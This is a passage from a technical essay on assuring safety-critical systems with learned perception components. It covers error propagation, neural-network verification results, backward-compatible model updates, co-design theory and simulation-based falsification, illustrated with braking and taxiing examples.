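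Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, still want perception components to have contracts. These would list sensor quality, environmental conditions and time limits, and would require the component to report "unknown" when an assumption fails or its uncertainty is too large. They describe the contracts as a record of intended conditions and properties rather than formal guarantees. They also concede that the link between physical observations and concepts such as "pedestrian" is often incomplete in open environments, and that perception alone cannot remove the resulting uncertainty.

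### Errors that grow from stage to stage

A function f has Lipschitz constant L if, for all inputs x and y,

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L · |x − y|.

In words, the output changes by at most L times as much as the input. For images, |x − y| can be the largest change in any single pixel value. Across k successive stages, each with constant L, an error at the start can grow by a factor of up to Lᵏ, which is 81 when L = 3 and k = 4. The stages may be layers inside one network or separate components, such as a detector followed by a tracker.

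Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, and the estimator's output also runs from 0 to 1, representing 0 to 100 metres. With the factor of 81, a change of one brightness step could move the reported distance by 81/255 of its range, or about 32 metres. To keep the change within 3 metres, the whole chain would need a constant of at most 0.03 × 255 = 7.65, which allows each of the four stages about 1.66.

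Stages can also add errors of their own. If each of the four adds an error of up to ε, the total can reach

ε(1 + L + L² + L³),

which is 40ε when L = 3. When L = 1, as in the analog picture circuit, it is 4ε.

These figures are worst cases. Four stages that each multiply a number by 3 do reach 81, but the bound assumes that every stage stretches the error by its full factor, in the direction that the next stage stretches most. For example, one stage might triple the first of two numbers and divide the second by 3, and the next might do the reverse. Each has a Lipschitz constant of 3, so the bound for the pair is 9, but together they return their input unchanged. Engineers who know only the constants therefore can't rule out growth by a factor of Lᵏ, though actual growth may be far smaller.

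Logic gates would score badly on this measure, because the bound for a hundred TTL inverters, each with a gain of at least 1.67, exceeds 10²². But noise margins keep valid signals out of the forbidden zone, where that gain occurs. The estimator has no such forbidden zone, since an obstacle can stand at any distance. A classifier resembles a gate in that it outputs one of a few labels, but an image of the road can lie right on the boundary between two labels, and no design rule keeps such images away from the camera.

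Analogue circuits are therefore a closer comparison than digital ones. They don't restore signals either, so their designers use few stages, bound the error of each and add up the bounds. The braking calculation follows the same method, with 3 metres reserved for the estimator's error. An analogue part can still have a contract without restoration, as the doubling amplifier showed. Engineers have a formula for the amplifier's intended output, and they can measure its error on a test bench by sweeping its single input across the whole range. They have no such formula for the estimator and cannot run such a sweep.

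### How a verifier proves a property of a network

A trained network is a fixed formula, so engineers can prove mathematical statements about it. The property they check most often is local robustness. A classifier f is locally robust at an image x₀ with radius ε if

f(x) = f(x₀) for every image x whose pixel values all lie within ε of those of x₀.

Local robustness has the form of a contract. The assumption is that the input x lies in a small box around one image x₀, and the guarantee limits the output. For a distance estimator, f(x) must stay within some tolerance δ of f(x₀). Local robustness does not require a definition of a pedestrian, because it only compares the network's outputs with one another.

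Many networks alternate weighted sums with a simple function, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers by zero. As a toy example, let x be a change in brightness, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and let the network compute

a = ReLU(x), b = ReLU(−x), reported distance = 35 + 2a + 2b.

An engineer wants to prove that the reported distance never exceeds 38 metres. Bound propagation carries ranges through the network from input to output. Here a and b each lie between 0 and 1, so the distance is at most 39 metres. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the 38-metre limit. No input produces 39, because a and b cannot both equal 1 at the same time, but the range calculation ignores the fact that both depend on x.

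Better verifiers track that dependence by bounding each ReLU above and below with straight lines. For x between −1 and 1, a is at most (1 + x)/2 and b is at most (1 − x)/2. When the verifier adds these bounds, x cancels, so a + b is at most 1. The distance is therefore at most 37, and the property holds.

Branch-and-bound reaches the same result by splitting the problem into cases. If x is positive or zero, then b = 0 and a is at most 1, which gives a limit of 37. If x is negative, then a = 0 and b is at most 1, which again gives 37. On a real network, a verifier combines the two methods. It computes bounds with straight lines, splits any case whose bounds are too loose, and repeats until it has proved every case, found an input that violates the property, or run out of time. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues,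 2026) ranks the tool α,β-CROWN first. This tool also adjusts the slopes of the lines to tighten the bounds and does much of the work in parallel on a graphics processor.

With n undecided ReLUs there can be as many as 2ⁿ cases. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues, who built an early verifier called Reluplex, proved that checking such properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, which makes it as hard in general as the satisfiability problems behind equivalence checking. Their proof turns logical formulas into networks. The condition "p or q or r" becomes

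1 − ReLU(1 − p − q − r),

which equals 1 if at least one of the variables is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. "Not p" becomes 1 − p, and extra ReLUs detect inputs other than 0 and 1. A verifier that was fast on every network would thus be fast on every formula, and nobody knows a method that is.

Like the Lipschitz bound, this result concerns the worst case. The 2026 competition included 100 networks that encode random formulas of up to 100 variables in this way. Four tools gave the right answer for all of them.

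### What verifiers solved in 2026

In the competition's main track, 13 tools worked on 3,373 problems in 24 groups. Each problem consisted of a network, a property and a time limit. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of them, or 94%, by proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in the other 1,182. It solved all 1,080 problems in one group, which concerned sentence classifiers with some 4,000 parameters (adjustable numbers). Without that group, its share is 91%.

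The table gives its results on image-processing networks and on ACAS Xu, a set of small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The numbers come from Ladner and colleagues.

| Problem group | Parameters per network | Property | Proofs | Counter-examples | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Correct advice over ranges of five inputs | 139 | 47 | 186 of 186 |
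| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Same label when pixels change by up to 1/255 | 123 | 0 | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | Same label under small pixel changes | 127 | 33 | 160 of 200 |
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | Same label when one, several or all pixels change | 18 | 0 | 18 of 18 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | Same label under pixel changes of five sizes | 0 | 36 | 36 of 45 |
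| MetaRoom | 0.5–7.4 million | Same label after a tiny camera movement | 93 | 6 | 99 of 100 |
| Generated road images | 0.5–68 million | Predicted distance close to the intended one | 8 | 12 | 20 of 21 |

Verification has improved. The first checks of the ACAS Xu networks took from seconds to days, and some never finished, whereas three tools now solve all 186 problems within a limit of about two minutes each. Case-splitting accounts for part of the progress. SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry that propagates bounds but never splits, found 544 proofs against α,β-CROWN's 1,982, though SuperSimple also ran without a graphics processor. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) includes a report from the α,β-CROWN team that a new way of discarding cases could more than halve the running time on some control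 problems.

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The vision transformers are about two thousand times smaller than VGGNet16, but they contain more kinds of curved function, which straight lines enclose less tightly. The transformer problems also exclude images that a basic verifier could handle, while some of the VGGNet16 problems change only a single pixel.

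Engineers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them somewhat less accurate. One network in the competition, trained to tolerate changes of 2/255 on small colour photographs, labels 84% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove 66% to be correct and robust. For a network of the same design trained to tolerate 8/255, the figures are 57% and 35%.

A reported proof is also only as reliable as the program that produced it. The organisers counted 94 wrong or unsupported answers from the tool NeuralSAT, 58 from nnenum and one from α,β-CROWN. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, far more than its rivals. These proofs are hard to confirm, because counterexamples normally expose false proofs and the proposers had filtered out most images with known counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months,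 mostly with an AI coding assistant, solved 3,108 problems without a recorded error. Ladner and colleagues' longer-term goal is for tools to output proofs that others can check. Rounding is another problem, because many verifiers model the network with exact real numbers while a computer runs it with rounded ones.

### Why pixel proofs do not cover rain or a new road

Suppose a verifier proved the estimator locally robust at every test image. An estimator that reported 35 metres for every image would also pass this check, so designers also need evidence that the estimates for the original test images are correct. Even then, the proof covers only a small box around each test image, and a new road produces images outside all of those boxes.

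The movements in the MetaRoom problems show how small the boxes can be. One example is a camera shift of 0.01 millimetres, which a car at 20 metres per second covers in half a microsecond.

Engineers can't include rain simply by enlarging ε. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.5, the box around every photograph contains the uniform grey image in which every value is 0.5. If one photograph shows an obstacle at 10 metres and another shows one at 50, an estimator that stayed within 3 metres of each photograph's true distance throughout its box would have to report both about 10 metres and about 50 metres for the grey image, which no single estimate can do. The same conflict arises whenever two images that need different answers differ by at most 2ε in every pixel value. A dark road with a pedestrian in dark clothes may differ from the same road without one by only a few brightness steps,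 so even a modest ε can make the requirement impossible to meet. A raindrop on the lens can change some pixels by far more than that.

The traffic-sign networks provide a measured example of a new road. Their developers trained them on German signs and then tested them on Belgian and Chinese signs of the types that also occur in Germany. One network labelled 96.5% of the German signs correctly, but 88.2% of the Belgian and 81.5% of the Chinese ones. A proof of robustness around the German test images would have given no warning of that drop. (For these networks the verifiers found no such proofs anyway, only counterexamples.)

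Some researchers replace the pixel box with a second network that generates images. In the table's group of generated road images, which is close to the braking example, the generator takes a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and produces a picture of a vehicle at that distance. An estimator network then estimates the distance from the picture. For a small range of distances and surroundings, the verifier checks that the estimate stays within a slightly larger range around the intended distance. Five inputs replace thousands of pixels, and the property concerns distance directly. But the proof covers only pictures that the generator can produce, and the generator is itself a learned component. If it never learned to draw glare, the proof doesn't cover glare. If it draws a vehicle at 30 metres when the input was 35, an estimator can satisfy the property and still be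 wrong about real roads.

### Specifications in human concepts

Concepts such as "wheels" or "pedestrian" apply to images that share hardly any pixel values, so a specification written in concepts could cover images outside the boxes. Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, tried to write such specifications using CLIP, a network trained on images with their captions. CLIP turns an image and a phrase into two lists of numbers, and the similarity of the lists measures how well the phrase fits the image. The researchers defined a logical language for statements about concepts and mapped the internal numbers of an image classifier to those of CLIP, which let them check statements about the classifier formally. Such a statement might require "wheels" to fit an image better than "wings" whenever the classifier answers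 "truck".

This gives engineers something precise to prove, but the proof is about CLIP's scores. If CLIP gives "wheels" a high score for a picture without wheels, the classifier can satisfy the specification and still be wrong. The map between the two networks can also add errors. To check whether CLIP's scores for "pedestrian" identify actual pedestrians, engineers would need either more labelled images or a definition of a pedestrian, and the lack of a definition was the original problem. The method is more convincing as a way to find faults, since people can inspect the images on which the classifier and CLIP disagree.

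Zheng and colleagues propose a more modest role for foundation models, the large general-purpose networks of which CLIP is an early example. In their research agenda, such a model drafts specifications by extracting requirements from ordinary documents, proposing formal conditions and pointing out missing assumptions. They would have engineers, not the model, check that each draft has correct syntax and consistent types, contains no contradictions, can be traced to the system's requirements and agrees with the system's observed behaviour.

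Programs can do the first three of these checks, but none of them would reveal a missing variable. If a model drafted the assumption "daylight, clean lens, no fog" for the distance estimator and overlooked low sun, the draft would pass all three. A comparison with recorded drives would expose the omission only if some of the drives included low sun.

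## Why a better learned component can make the system worse

In the contract algebra, one part can always replace another if its contract refines the old one, as with the brakes that achieved 9 metres per second squared instead of 8. Suppliers also replace learned components, usually because they have more data or a better network design, and they justify the change by a higher average accuracy on test images. But higher accuracy is not the same as refinement, and a system can get worse when engineers treat it as if it were.

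### Accuracy and refinement

Let S be the set of situations in which an old detector gives the right answer. If the designers of the other parts rely on the detector throughout S, they are using a contract with the assumption "the situation is in S" and the guarantee "the answer is right". A new detector satisfies this contract only if it is also right everywhere in S. Accuracy measures only how large the set of situations with right answers is, so a more accurate detector can still be wrong somewhere in S and break the contract.

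Suppose the braking system has a detector that detects 95% of the obstacles ahead, so it misses 500 out of 10,000. The designers notice that all the misses happen at night, so they add a radar that operates after dark and catches 96% of the obstacles the detector misses. The car then fails to react to 20 obstacles in 10,000.

A new version of the detector finds 97% of obstacles and misses 300. Of those, 225 are night-time obstacles that the old version also missed, and the radar catches all but 9 of them. The other 75 are daylight obstacles that the old version detected, and there is no radar to catch them. The car now fails to react to 75 + 9 = 84 obstacles, more than four times as many as before. The update would have done harm even with only nine new misses in daylight.

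This does not contradict the refinement theorem. If the contract requires only that the detector find at least 95% of obstacles in a given mix of situations, the new version satisfies it. But the designers who limited the radar to the night also relied on the detector not missing obstacles in daylight, and they never wrote that into the contract. Such unwritten assumptions are hard to avoid with a learned component, because nobody has a complete contract for it and engineers adjust the rest of the system to the behaviour they observe.

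*Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) calls models that depend on one another in this way entangled, and quotes a summary from *Hidden technical debt in machine learning systems* (Sculley and colleagues, 2015): "changing anything changes everything". It contrasts them with well-designed software modules, where it says that improving one is guaranteed to improve the whole. This overstates the difference, because improving a part of ordinary software can also make the whole worse. The image decoder, for example, delayed the brakes by finishing early.

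### How many new errors an update brings

*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) counted negative flips, the images that an old classifier labelled correctly and a new one labelled wrongly. The test used ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and replaced a network called ResNet-18 with the larger ResNet-50. The error rate fell from 30.24% to 25.85%, but 4.89% of the images were negative flips. The update therefore corrected about 9.3% of the images, but nearly a fifth of the new network's errors were on images the old network had labelled correctly, which is close to the quarter in the braking example.

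Retraining alone can change which inputs a model gets wrong. When Yan and colleagues trained ResNet-18 twice on the same images from different random starting weights, the two networks had almost the same error rate (30.24% and 30.29%), but on 6.44% of all test images the first was right and the second was wrong. This also happened when both versions started from the same pretrained network. On a collection of wildlife photographs, 7.77% of the images went from right to wrong.

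To reduce negative flips, they added a term to the quantity that training minimises:

loss = ordinary loss + Σ (α + β · c) · D(new, old)

The sum runs over the training images. D measures how far the new network's raw scores are from the old network's, and c is 1 if the old network was right and 0 otherwise. The new network learns to resemble the old one, most closely on images the old one got right. Yan and colleagues call this focal distillation, and it worked best with α = 1 and β between 5 and 10. It helped much less with α = 0, when the new network imitated the old one only on those images.

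These are their results for the change from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50:

| How the new network was trained | Error rate | Newly wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 25.85% | 4.89% |
| Extra weight on images the old network got right | 24.41% | 3.78% |
| Focal distillation | 26.32% | 2.90% |
| Averages of 16 networks, both old and new | 22.20% | 1.64% |

Focal distillation removed about 40% of the new errors but lost about a tenth of the improvement in accuracy. Averaging 16 networks did better on both measures, but a car would have to run all 16 for every image. None of the methods eliminated all the new errors, which refinement would require. The new errors were also hard to identify from estimated uncertainty, which tended to be high for those images but was also high for many others.

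The method also compares answers only on unaltered photographs. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) notes that the method was not designed to prevent losses of robustness. Engineers who have proved the old network locally robust must therefore run the verifier again after every update.

### When a person relies on the component

A driver who supervises an automated car learns when to trust it, and an update can make that knowledge wrong. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) describe updates that avoid this as backward compatible, a term from software engineering. They call an update globally compatible if the new version is right wherever the old one was, which is the condition on S above. It is locally compatible with a particular user if this holds wherever the user trusted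 the old version. Local compatibility is enough for that user, just as the braking system needed the old accuracy only in daylight.

In an online game that tested the effect, players judged 150 objects, one at a time, with advice from a program that was right 80% of the time. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents, and accepting wrong advice cost 16 cents. Players could instead give up the reward in exchange for a guaranteed correct answer, and so neither gain nor lose money. The program's errors followed a simple rule, such as always being wrong about blue squares, so attentive players could learn when to distrust it.

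Halfway through the experiment, the researchers raised the program's accuracy to 85%. When the new errors were a subset of the old ones (for example, only small blue squares), the players' earnings rose. When the update introduced new kinds of errors, players earned less than those whose program had stayed at 80%, because they had to relearn the updated program's weaknesses.

The rewards make this result easy to obtain. A player who knew the program's errors perfectly would earn an average of 3.2 cents per object before the update and 3.4 after it, a gain of 15 cents over the remaining 75 objects, but a single mistake caused by the update costs 16 cents. Bansal and colleagues chose the penalty to imitate high-stakes decisions, and emergency braking is such a case. The result would be weaker where errors do less harm or where people have longer to adapt.

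They also trained classifiers on 200 examples, retrained them on 5,000, and measured the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also got right. The tasks were predicting reoffending, loan defaults and deaths in hospital. The share ranged from 40% to 76%, even though the new version was the better predictor every time. Some of the lost answers may have been lucky guesses, since a classifier trained on 200 examples is weak.

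Bansal and colleagues reduced new errors by giving extra weight to the examples that the old version got right, which is the formula in the second row of the table. They found that this worked better than imitating the old version. Yan and colleagues preferred imitation, and on their wildlife photographs the extra weight raised new errors from 7.77% to 11.07%. The old models probably explain much of the difference. Bansal and colleagues' old classifier was trained on 200 examples, so imitating it meant copying unreliable probabilities, while Yan and colleagues' old ResNet-18 was trained on the full set of images and was worth imitating.

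### Why retraining the rest of the system may not help

Retraining every component that uses the updated one does not always fix the problem. Wu and colleagues call an update a self-defeating improvement if the new upstream model has a lower test error but some downstream model gets worse, even after engineers retrain it on the new model's output.

For a downstream model w that uses the output of an upstream model v, they divide the error into parts. Let E(w, v) be the expected error of the pair, E* the lowest error that any model could achieve from the original data, E†(v) the lowest that any model could achieve using v's output, and E_H(v) the lowest among models of the type the engineers have chosen. Then

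E(w, v) − E* = [E†(v) − E*] + [E_H(v) − E†(v)] + [E(w, v) − E_H(v)].

The brackets contain the upstream error, the approximation error and the estimation error, in that order. A self-defeating improvement must increase at least one of them.

Upstream error grows when v improves at something w does not need but loses something w does need. For example, a network that separates cats from dogs may improve by describing all dogs alike, which makes its output useless to a model that identifies breeds. Approximation error grows when v's new output requires a rule that w cannot represent, such as a curved boundary when w can only draw straight ones. Estimation error grows when w can represent the right rule but has too few training examples to find it.

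When a system uses two upstream models, improving one can also remove useful differences between them. Suppose a camera model misses 10 obstacles in 100, a radar model misses 6 others, and the car brakes when either reports an obstacle, so it brakes for all 100. A new camera model misses only 6, but they are the same 6 that the radar model misses, so the car now fails to brake for those 6. Retraining the part that combines their reports cannot recover obstacles that neither model reports.

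Wu and colleagues looked for the effect in a system like those used in self-driving cars. Two cameras side by side photograph a street, and a network estimates each point's disparity, the number of pixels by which it shifts between the two pictures. A fixed formula converts disparities into distances, and separately trained detectors use these to locate cars and pedestrians in three dimensions. The researchers improved the disparity network by training it to minimise errors in disparity instead of distance, and retrained the detectors. The detector scores below are average precision, which has a maximum of 100 and is higher when a detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms.

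| | Old disparity network | New disparity network | True disparities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean disparity error | 1.28 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Cars, Point-RCNN detector | 39.91 | 38.75 | 68.06 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet detector | 33.64 | 32.78 | 55.46 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN detector | 34.42 | 27.64 | 55.19 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet detector | 43.02 | 43.10 | 62.16 |

The loss for cars probably comes from upstream errors in disparity. Distance equals a constant divided by disparity. With a constant of 400, an obstacle 10 metres away has a disparity of 40 pixels, and a one-pixel error changes the calculated distance by about 0.3 metres. At 50 metres the disparity is 8 pixels, and a one-pixel error that reduces it to 7 gives a distance of 57 metres. The new network was more accurate for points within 20 metres but less accurate for points farther away, where most of the cars were.

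The pedestrian results need a different explanation, because Wu and colleagues scored only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the new disparities were better. But the detectors had also trained on distant pedestrians, whose noisier shapes seem to have made it harder to learn what a pedestrian looks like. When the researchers removed distant pedestrians from the training data, the new disparity network gave better results than the old one with both detectors. Even so, Point-RCNN reached only 34.20, slightly below the 34.42 it had scored with the original disparity network and training data.

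The drop for cars is about one point, which is small compared with the 28 points that perfect disparities would add for Point-RCNN. Wu and colleagues note that upstream improvements usually help. Their experiment shows that engineers cannot assume a particular update will help, and that finding the cause of a drop may take further experiments on the whole system.

Testing each change separately against the old system is not enough either, because changes that are safe individually can do harm in combination. *MedForge-RSI* (2026) reports on a detector of faked medical images that revises its own directives while in use. In one run it adopted seven changes together, each of which had been safe individually. Afterwards it recognised 94% of real images but only 72% of fakes, whereas before it had been better at recognising fakes. Ten further rounds of revision did not repair it. These were changes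 to directives rather than a retrained network, but testing retrained components one at a time would leave their combined effects untested in the same way.

### Choosing parts that depend on one another

Engineers can use contracts to check whether given parts fit together. They also have to choose the parts, and those choices can depend on one another in a circle. For instance, a larger battery supplies more power but adds weight, and a heavier robot needs more power.

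*A Mathematical Theory of Co-Design* (Censi, 2015) describes each component by a map h from the function required of it to the least resources that can provide it. For a motor, the function might be torque and speed, and the resources might be cost, mass and current. Often there is no single least option, so h returns a set of options, none of which beats another in every respect. For example, a computer that costs $100 and uses 50 watts is neither better nor worse than one that costs $200 and uses 30. Censi requires h to be monotone, meaning that requiring more function never reduces the resources needed.

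Consider a small delivery robot with a battery of mass m kilograms. The heavier the robot is, the longer it takes to stop, so its detector must recognise obstacles from 10 + m metres away. The computer needs 20 watts for each metre of that range. The battery stores 150 watt-hours per kilogram and must last three hours, so each watt requires 0.02 kilograms of battery. A robot that carries m kilograms of battery therefore needs

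h(m) = 0.02 × 20 × (10 + m) = 4 + 0.4m

kilograms of battery. To find the smallest one that works, start with no battery and apply h repeatedly:

0, 4, 5.6, 6.24, 6.496, …

The masses approach 6.67 kilograms, the solution of m = 4 + 0.4m. This solution is called a fixed point because applying h leaves it unchanged. At this mass, the detector needs a range of 16.7 metres and the computer needs 333 watts.

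Monotonicity ensures that this procedure never overshoots. If a battery of mass M works, then h(M) ≤ M. Since 0 ≤ M, monotonicity gives h(0) ≤ h(M) ≤ M, and applying h again gives h(h(0)) ≤ M. Repeating this shows that every mass in the sequence is at most M, so the limit is no heavier than any battery that works. To ensure that the limit itself works, Censi also assumes a mild form of continuity, which still allows jumps such as rounding up to the next size in a catalogue. With batteries of 4, 6, 8 and 10 kilograms, the sequence is 0, 4, 6, 8, 8, and the designer buys the 8-kilogram battery.

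If the detector were less efficient and the computer needed 50 watts per metre, h(m) would be 10 + m. Every step would then add 10 kilograms, so no battery of this type would be large enough. Censi includes infinity among the possible values so that the procedure still has an answer in this case, which is that the design is infeasible.

He proves that any network of monotone components, even one with loops, is also monotone, and that the same iteration finds all the network's best trade-offs if engineers can solve each component separately. Unlike the guarantees of most optimisation methods, this one does not require continuous quantities or a convex problem. The Python library *codesign-mcdp* (2026) implements the iteration.

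### Where the theory assumes that better never hurts

When designers connect two components in this theory, they require only that one provide at least as much as the other needs. This is reasonable for a battery, since spare charge does no harm and designers count the extra mass separately. Whether it is reasonable for a detector depends on how they measure quality. If they use average accuracy, a detector with 97% accuracy meets a controller's requirement of 95%, so the update that quadrupled the missed obstacles still meets the requirement.

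They can avoid this particular mistake with a finer measure. Suppose 8,000 of the 10,000 obstacles in the braking example appear in daylight and the rest at night. The old detector finds all of the daylight obstacles and 75% of the night ones, while the new detector finds 99.1% and 88.75%. Neither is better in both conditions, so the theory no longer permits replacing the old detector with the new one. Measuring disparity errors separately for near and far points would also have shown that the new network of Wu and colleagues was not better for both.

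But errors can also move within a category. A later version might find more obstacles both by day and by night and still begin to miss white lorries in daylight. Only the condition on S, that the new detector be right wherever the old one was, rules out every such case, and engineers cannot check that condition for every situation that can occur on a road.

### Adding probabilities to co-design

A learned component's requirements are also often uncertain. Earlier versions of co-design theory represented this uncertainty by a best and a worst case. *Distributional Uncertainty and Adaptive Decision-Making in System Co-design* (Huang and Zardini, 2026) uses probabilities instead. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the robot's detector needs 20 watts per metre and a 10% chance that it needs 30. At 30 watts per metre, h(m) = 6 + 0.6m, and the smallest battery weighs 15 kilograms instead of 6.67.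 The older theory would give the designer only the range from 6.67 to 15 kilograms. With probabilities, the designer also knows that an 8-kilogram battery has a 90% chance of being sufficient.

The order of decisions also matters. A designer who must buy the battery first and wants to be certain it is large enough has to choose 15 kilograms, while one who can first measure the detector's consumption needs 7.5 kilograms on average. In a case study of a delivery drone, Huang and Zardini found that postponing choices substantially reduced the expected lifetime cost for some payloads, although the most expensive outcomes sometimes got worse.

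The mathematics is harder than the example suggests, because the uncertainty is about the whole relation between a component's function and its resources, not a single number. Huang and Zardini prove that ordinary probability theory cannot support all the operations they need on such relations. They use a newer framework that supports these operations and correctly combines the probabilities of connected components.

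Guaranteed bounds can still be very loose. The drone model has 30 uncertain quantities, each with a 90% chance of lying within 5% of its nominal value. If they are independent, the probability that all 30 lie within their ranges is only 0.9³⁰, or about 4.2%, so the composed bound is guaranteed to hold with only that probability. In simulations, more than 90% of the lowest lifetime costs fell inside the bound. If the quantities are not independent, for example because a hot day affects both the battery and the motor, designers have to model the temperature as a shared input.

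Huang and Zardini include learned components among the sources of uncertainty and suggest characterising them by testing them on a distribution of cases. However, their drone's perception system is fixed, so they do not test the effect of changing the detector. Every relation they assign a probability to is also still monotone. Their theory can represent uncertainty about how much power a detector will need or how accurate it will be, but it still assumes that a controller that works with one detector will work with any higher-ranked detector.

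## Deriving a component's requirements from the whole system

Engineers can require a car to stop at least 2 metres short of an obstacle even if they cannot define a pedestrian in pixels. From this requirement on the whole car and precise descriptions of its brakes and controller, they can calculate what the learned distance estimator must deliver. The calculation compares the estimator's output with the true distance, so it doesn't require a theory of how roads and weather produce images.

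Suppose the carmaker keeps the 34-metre threshold, which allows for an error of 3 metres at 20 metres per second, while the speed varies. At v metres per second, the car covers 0.2v metres before the brakes engage and v²/16 metres while they act, and it must have 2 metres left. The reported distance may therefore exceed the true one by at most

e(v) = 34 − 2 − 0.2v − v²/16.

| Speed | Distance needed, including the gap | Tolerable overestimate |
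|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 10.3 m | 23.8 m |
| 15 m/s | 19.1 m | 14.9 m |
| 20 m/s | 31.0 m | 3.0 m |
| 21 m/s | 33.8 m | 0.2 m |
| 22 m/s | 36.7 m | None |

An estimator that overestimates the distance by 10 metres is safe at 15 metres per second but dangerous at 20, so a single accuracy figure is not a suitable requirement. The direction of the error also matters, because an estimate that is too low only makes the car brake early, a nuisance that the carmaker can limit with a separate contract. Many errors don't matter, and if the obstacle is 100 metres away, for example, the controller does the same thing whether the estimator reports 60 metres or 200. At 20 metres per second, safety requires only that the estimate has fallen to 34 metres by the time the obstacle is 31 metres away.

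The last row shows a fault outside the estimator. Above about 21.1 metres per second (76 km/h), even a perfect estimator can't satisfy the requirement, so the carmaker has to change the threshold or the brakes.

### Always right and always wrong

Few systems are simple enough for a formula like this, but engineers can often simulate them. *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) used simulation to find where a learned component's mistakes can matter. Falsification means searching for a run that violates the requirement.

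Their simulated car has a radar with a range of 30 metres. Beyond that range it depends on a camera and an image classifier, which tells the braking system whether there is a vehicle ahead. The requirement is that the distance to a stationary vehicle never reaches zero. Each test consists of an initial speed of up to 40 miles per hour, an initial distance of up to 60 metres, and a picture. There are far too many possible pictures to search, so the method begins without them:

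1. Replace the classifier with an imaginary one that is always right, and record the speeds and distances at which the car avoids a collision.
2. Do the same with a classifier that is always wrong.
3. Keep the combinations that are safe in the first case and unsafe in the second. Dreossi and colleagues call these the region of uncertainty.
4. Search the pictures that belong to this region for real misclassifications.
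5. Simulate the whole car with each misclassification to see whether it crashes.

Suppose the car in the braking example also had a radar that triggered full braking at 30 metres. Below about 19.6 metres per second, the radar alone would stop the car in time. Above 21.1, the car could not stop in time even with a perfect estimator. The estimator's errors could break the requirement only at speeds in between, so engineers would need to examine only the pictures the camera might take at those speeds.

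For the fourth step, Dreossi and colleagues generated pictures of a car on a desert road, varying only its sideways position, its distance and the brightness. They ran two classifiers, AlexNet and Inception-v3, on 1,000 pictures spread evenly over these three dimensions, and interpolated between the results to predict where else each would fail. AlexNet tended to recognise cars in either lane but miss those in the middle of the road, perhaps because few of its training pictures showed cars there.

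Some of AlexNet's mistakes caused collisions. With a car in the middle of a dim picture, the braking system failed to prevent a collision when it started at 25 miles per hour from 40 metres away, at 27 from 45 metres and at 31 from 56 metres. When the researchers moved the car in the second case to the side of the road, AlexNet recognised it and there was no collision. Other misclassifications in the region were harmless, for example at 28 miles per hour and 50 metres. Inception-v3 missed one car among many that it recognised, but that car was less than 5 metres away, where the braking system does not use the classifier.

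The researchers also trained a network to detect cows in a driving simulator. It classified 95% of its validation images correctly, but they found a cluster of images that it got wrong. In most simulations that used these images, the car hit the cow.

This kind of search can find failures but can't show that there are none. In *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018) objected that falsification helps with debugging but it is unclear how it could provide guarantees. Dreossi and colleagues did not claim that it could, but they suggested that the same division of work could support a proof if a verifier handled the two imaginary classifiers and a systematic procedure covered the whole region of uncertainty. Covering the region is the hard part, because their pictures varied in only three respects and a person had to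 define by hand which picture corresponded to which distance.

The third step also assumes that the always-wrong classifier is the worst possible one. This is reasonable when detecting an obstacle can only make the car brake sooner, but less so for steering, where a mix of right and wrong answers may do more harm than a constant error. It is also less reasonable for a component that estimates a position, because the estimate can be wrong in many different ways.

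### The weakest assumption for a taxiing aircraft

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, assumed that the perception component could output anything at any moment, so they did not have to choose a worst classifier. They then computed which sequences of outputs keep the system safe.

Their example is an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. TaxiNet, a 24-layer neural network, uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line in metres and the angle between its heading and the line in degrees. A controller steers according to these estimates, in a closed loop like the braking system's. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and never turn more than 35 degrees away from it.

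The model of this system is coarse. Its simplest version divides the taxiway into three zones (left, centre and right, with the centre zone extending 2.7 metres either side of the line) and the heading into three ranges (left, straight and right), so TaxiNet can give nine different estimates. The controller responds with a command to go straight, turn left or turn right, and each command moves the aircraft to a new zone and heading.

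The researchers first checked the model with perfect perception and found no violations, so any failure would have to come from wrong estimates. They then allowed all nine estimates in every situation, whatever the true position, and applied the following algorithm:

1. Combine the controller and the aircraft into one model, and add an error state that the model enters whenever it breaks a safety rule.
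2. Work backwards from the error state. If the aircraft can get from some state to an error without any further estimate, that state counts as an error too, because perception can no longer prevent the violation.
3. Merge the states that an observer who sees only the chosen signals could not tell apart. If any state in a merged group is an error, the whole group counts as an error.
4. Allow every sequence of estimates that can never occur in the model, since it does no harm.
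5. Delete the error state and every step that leads to it. The remaining sequences form the assumption.

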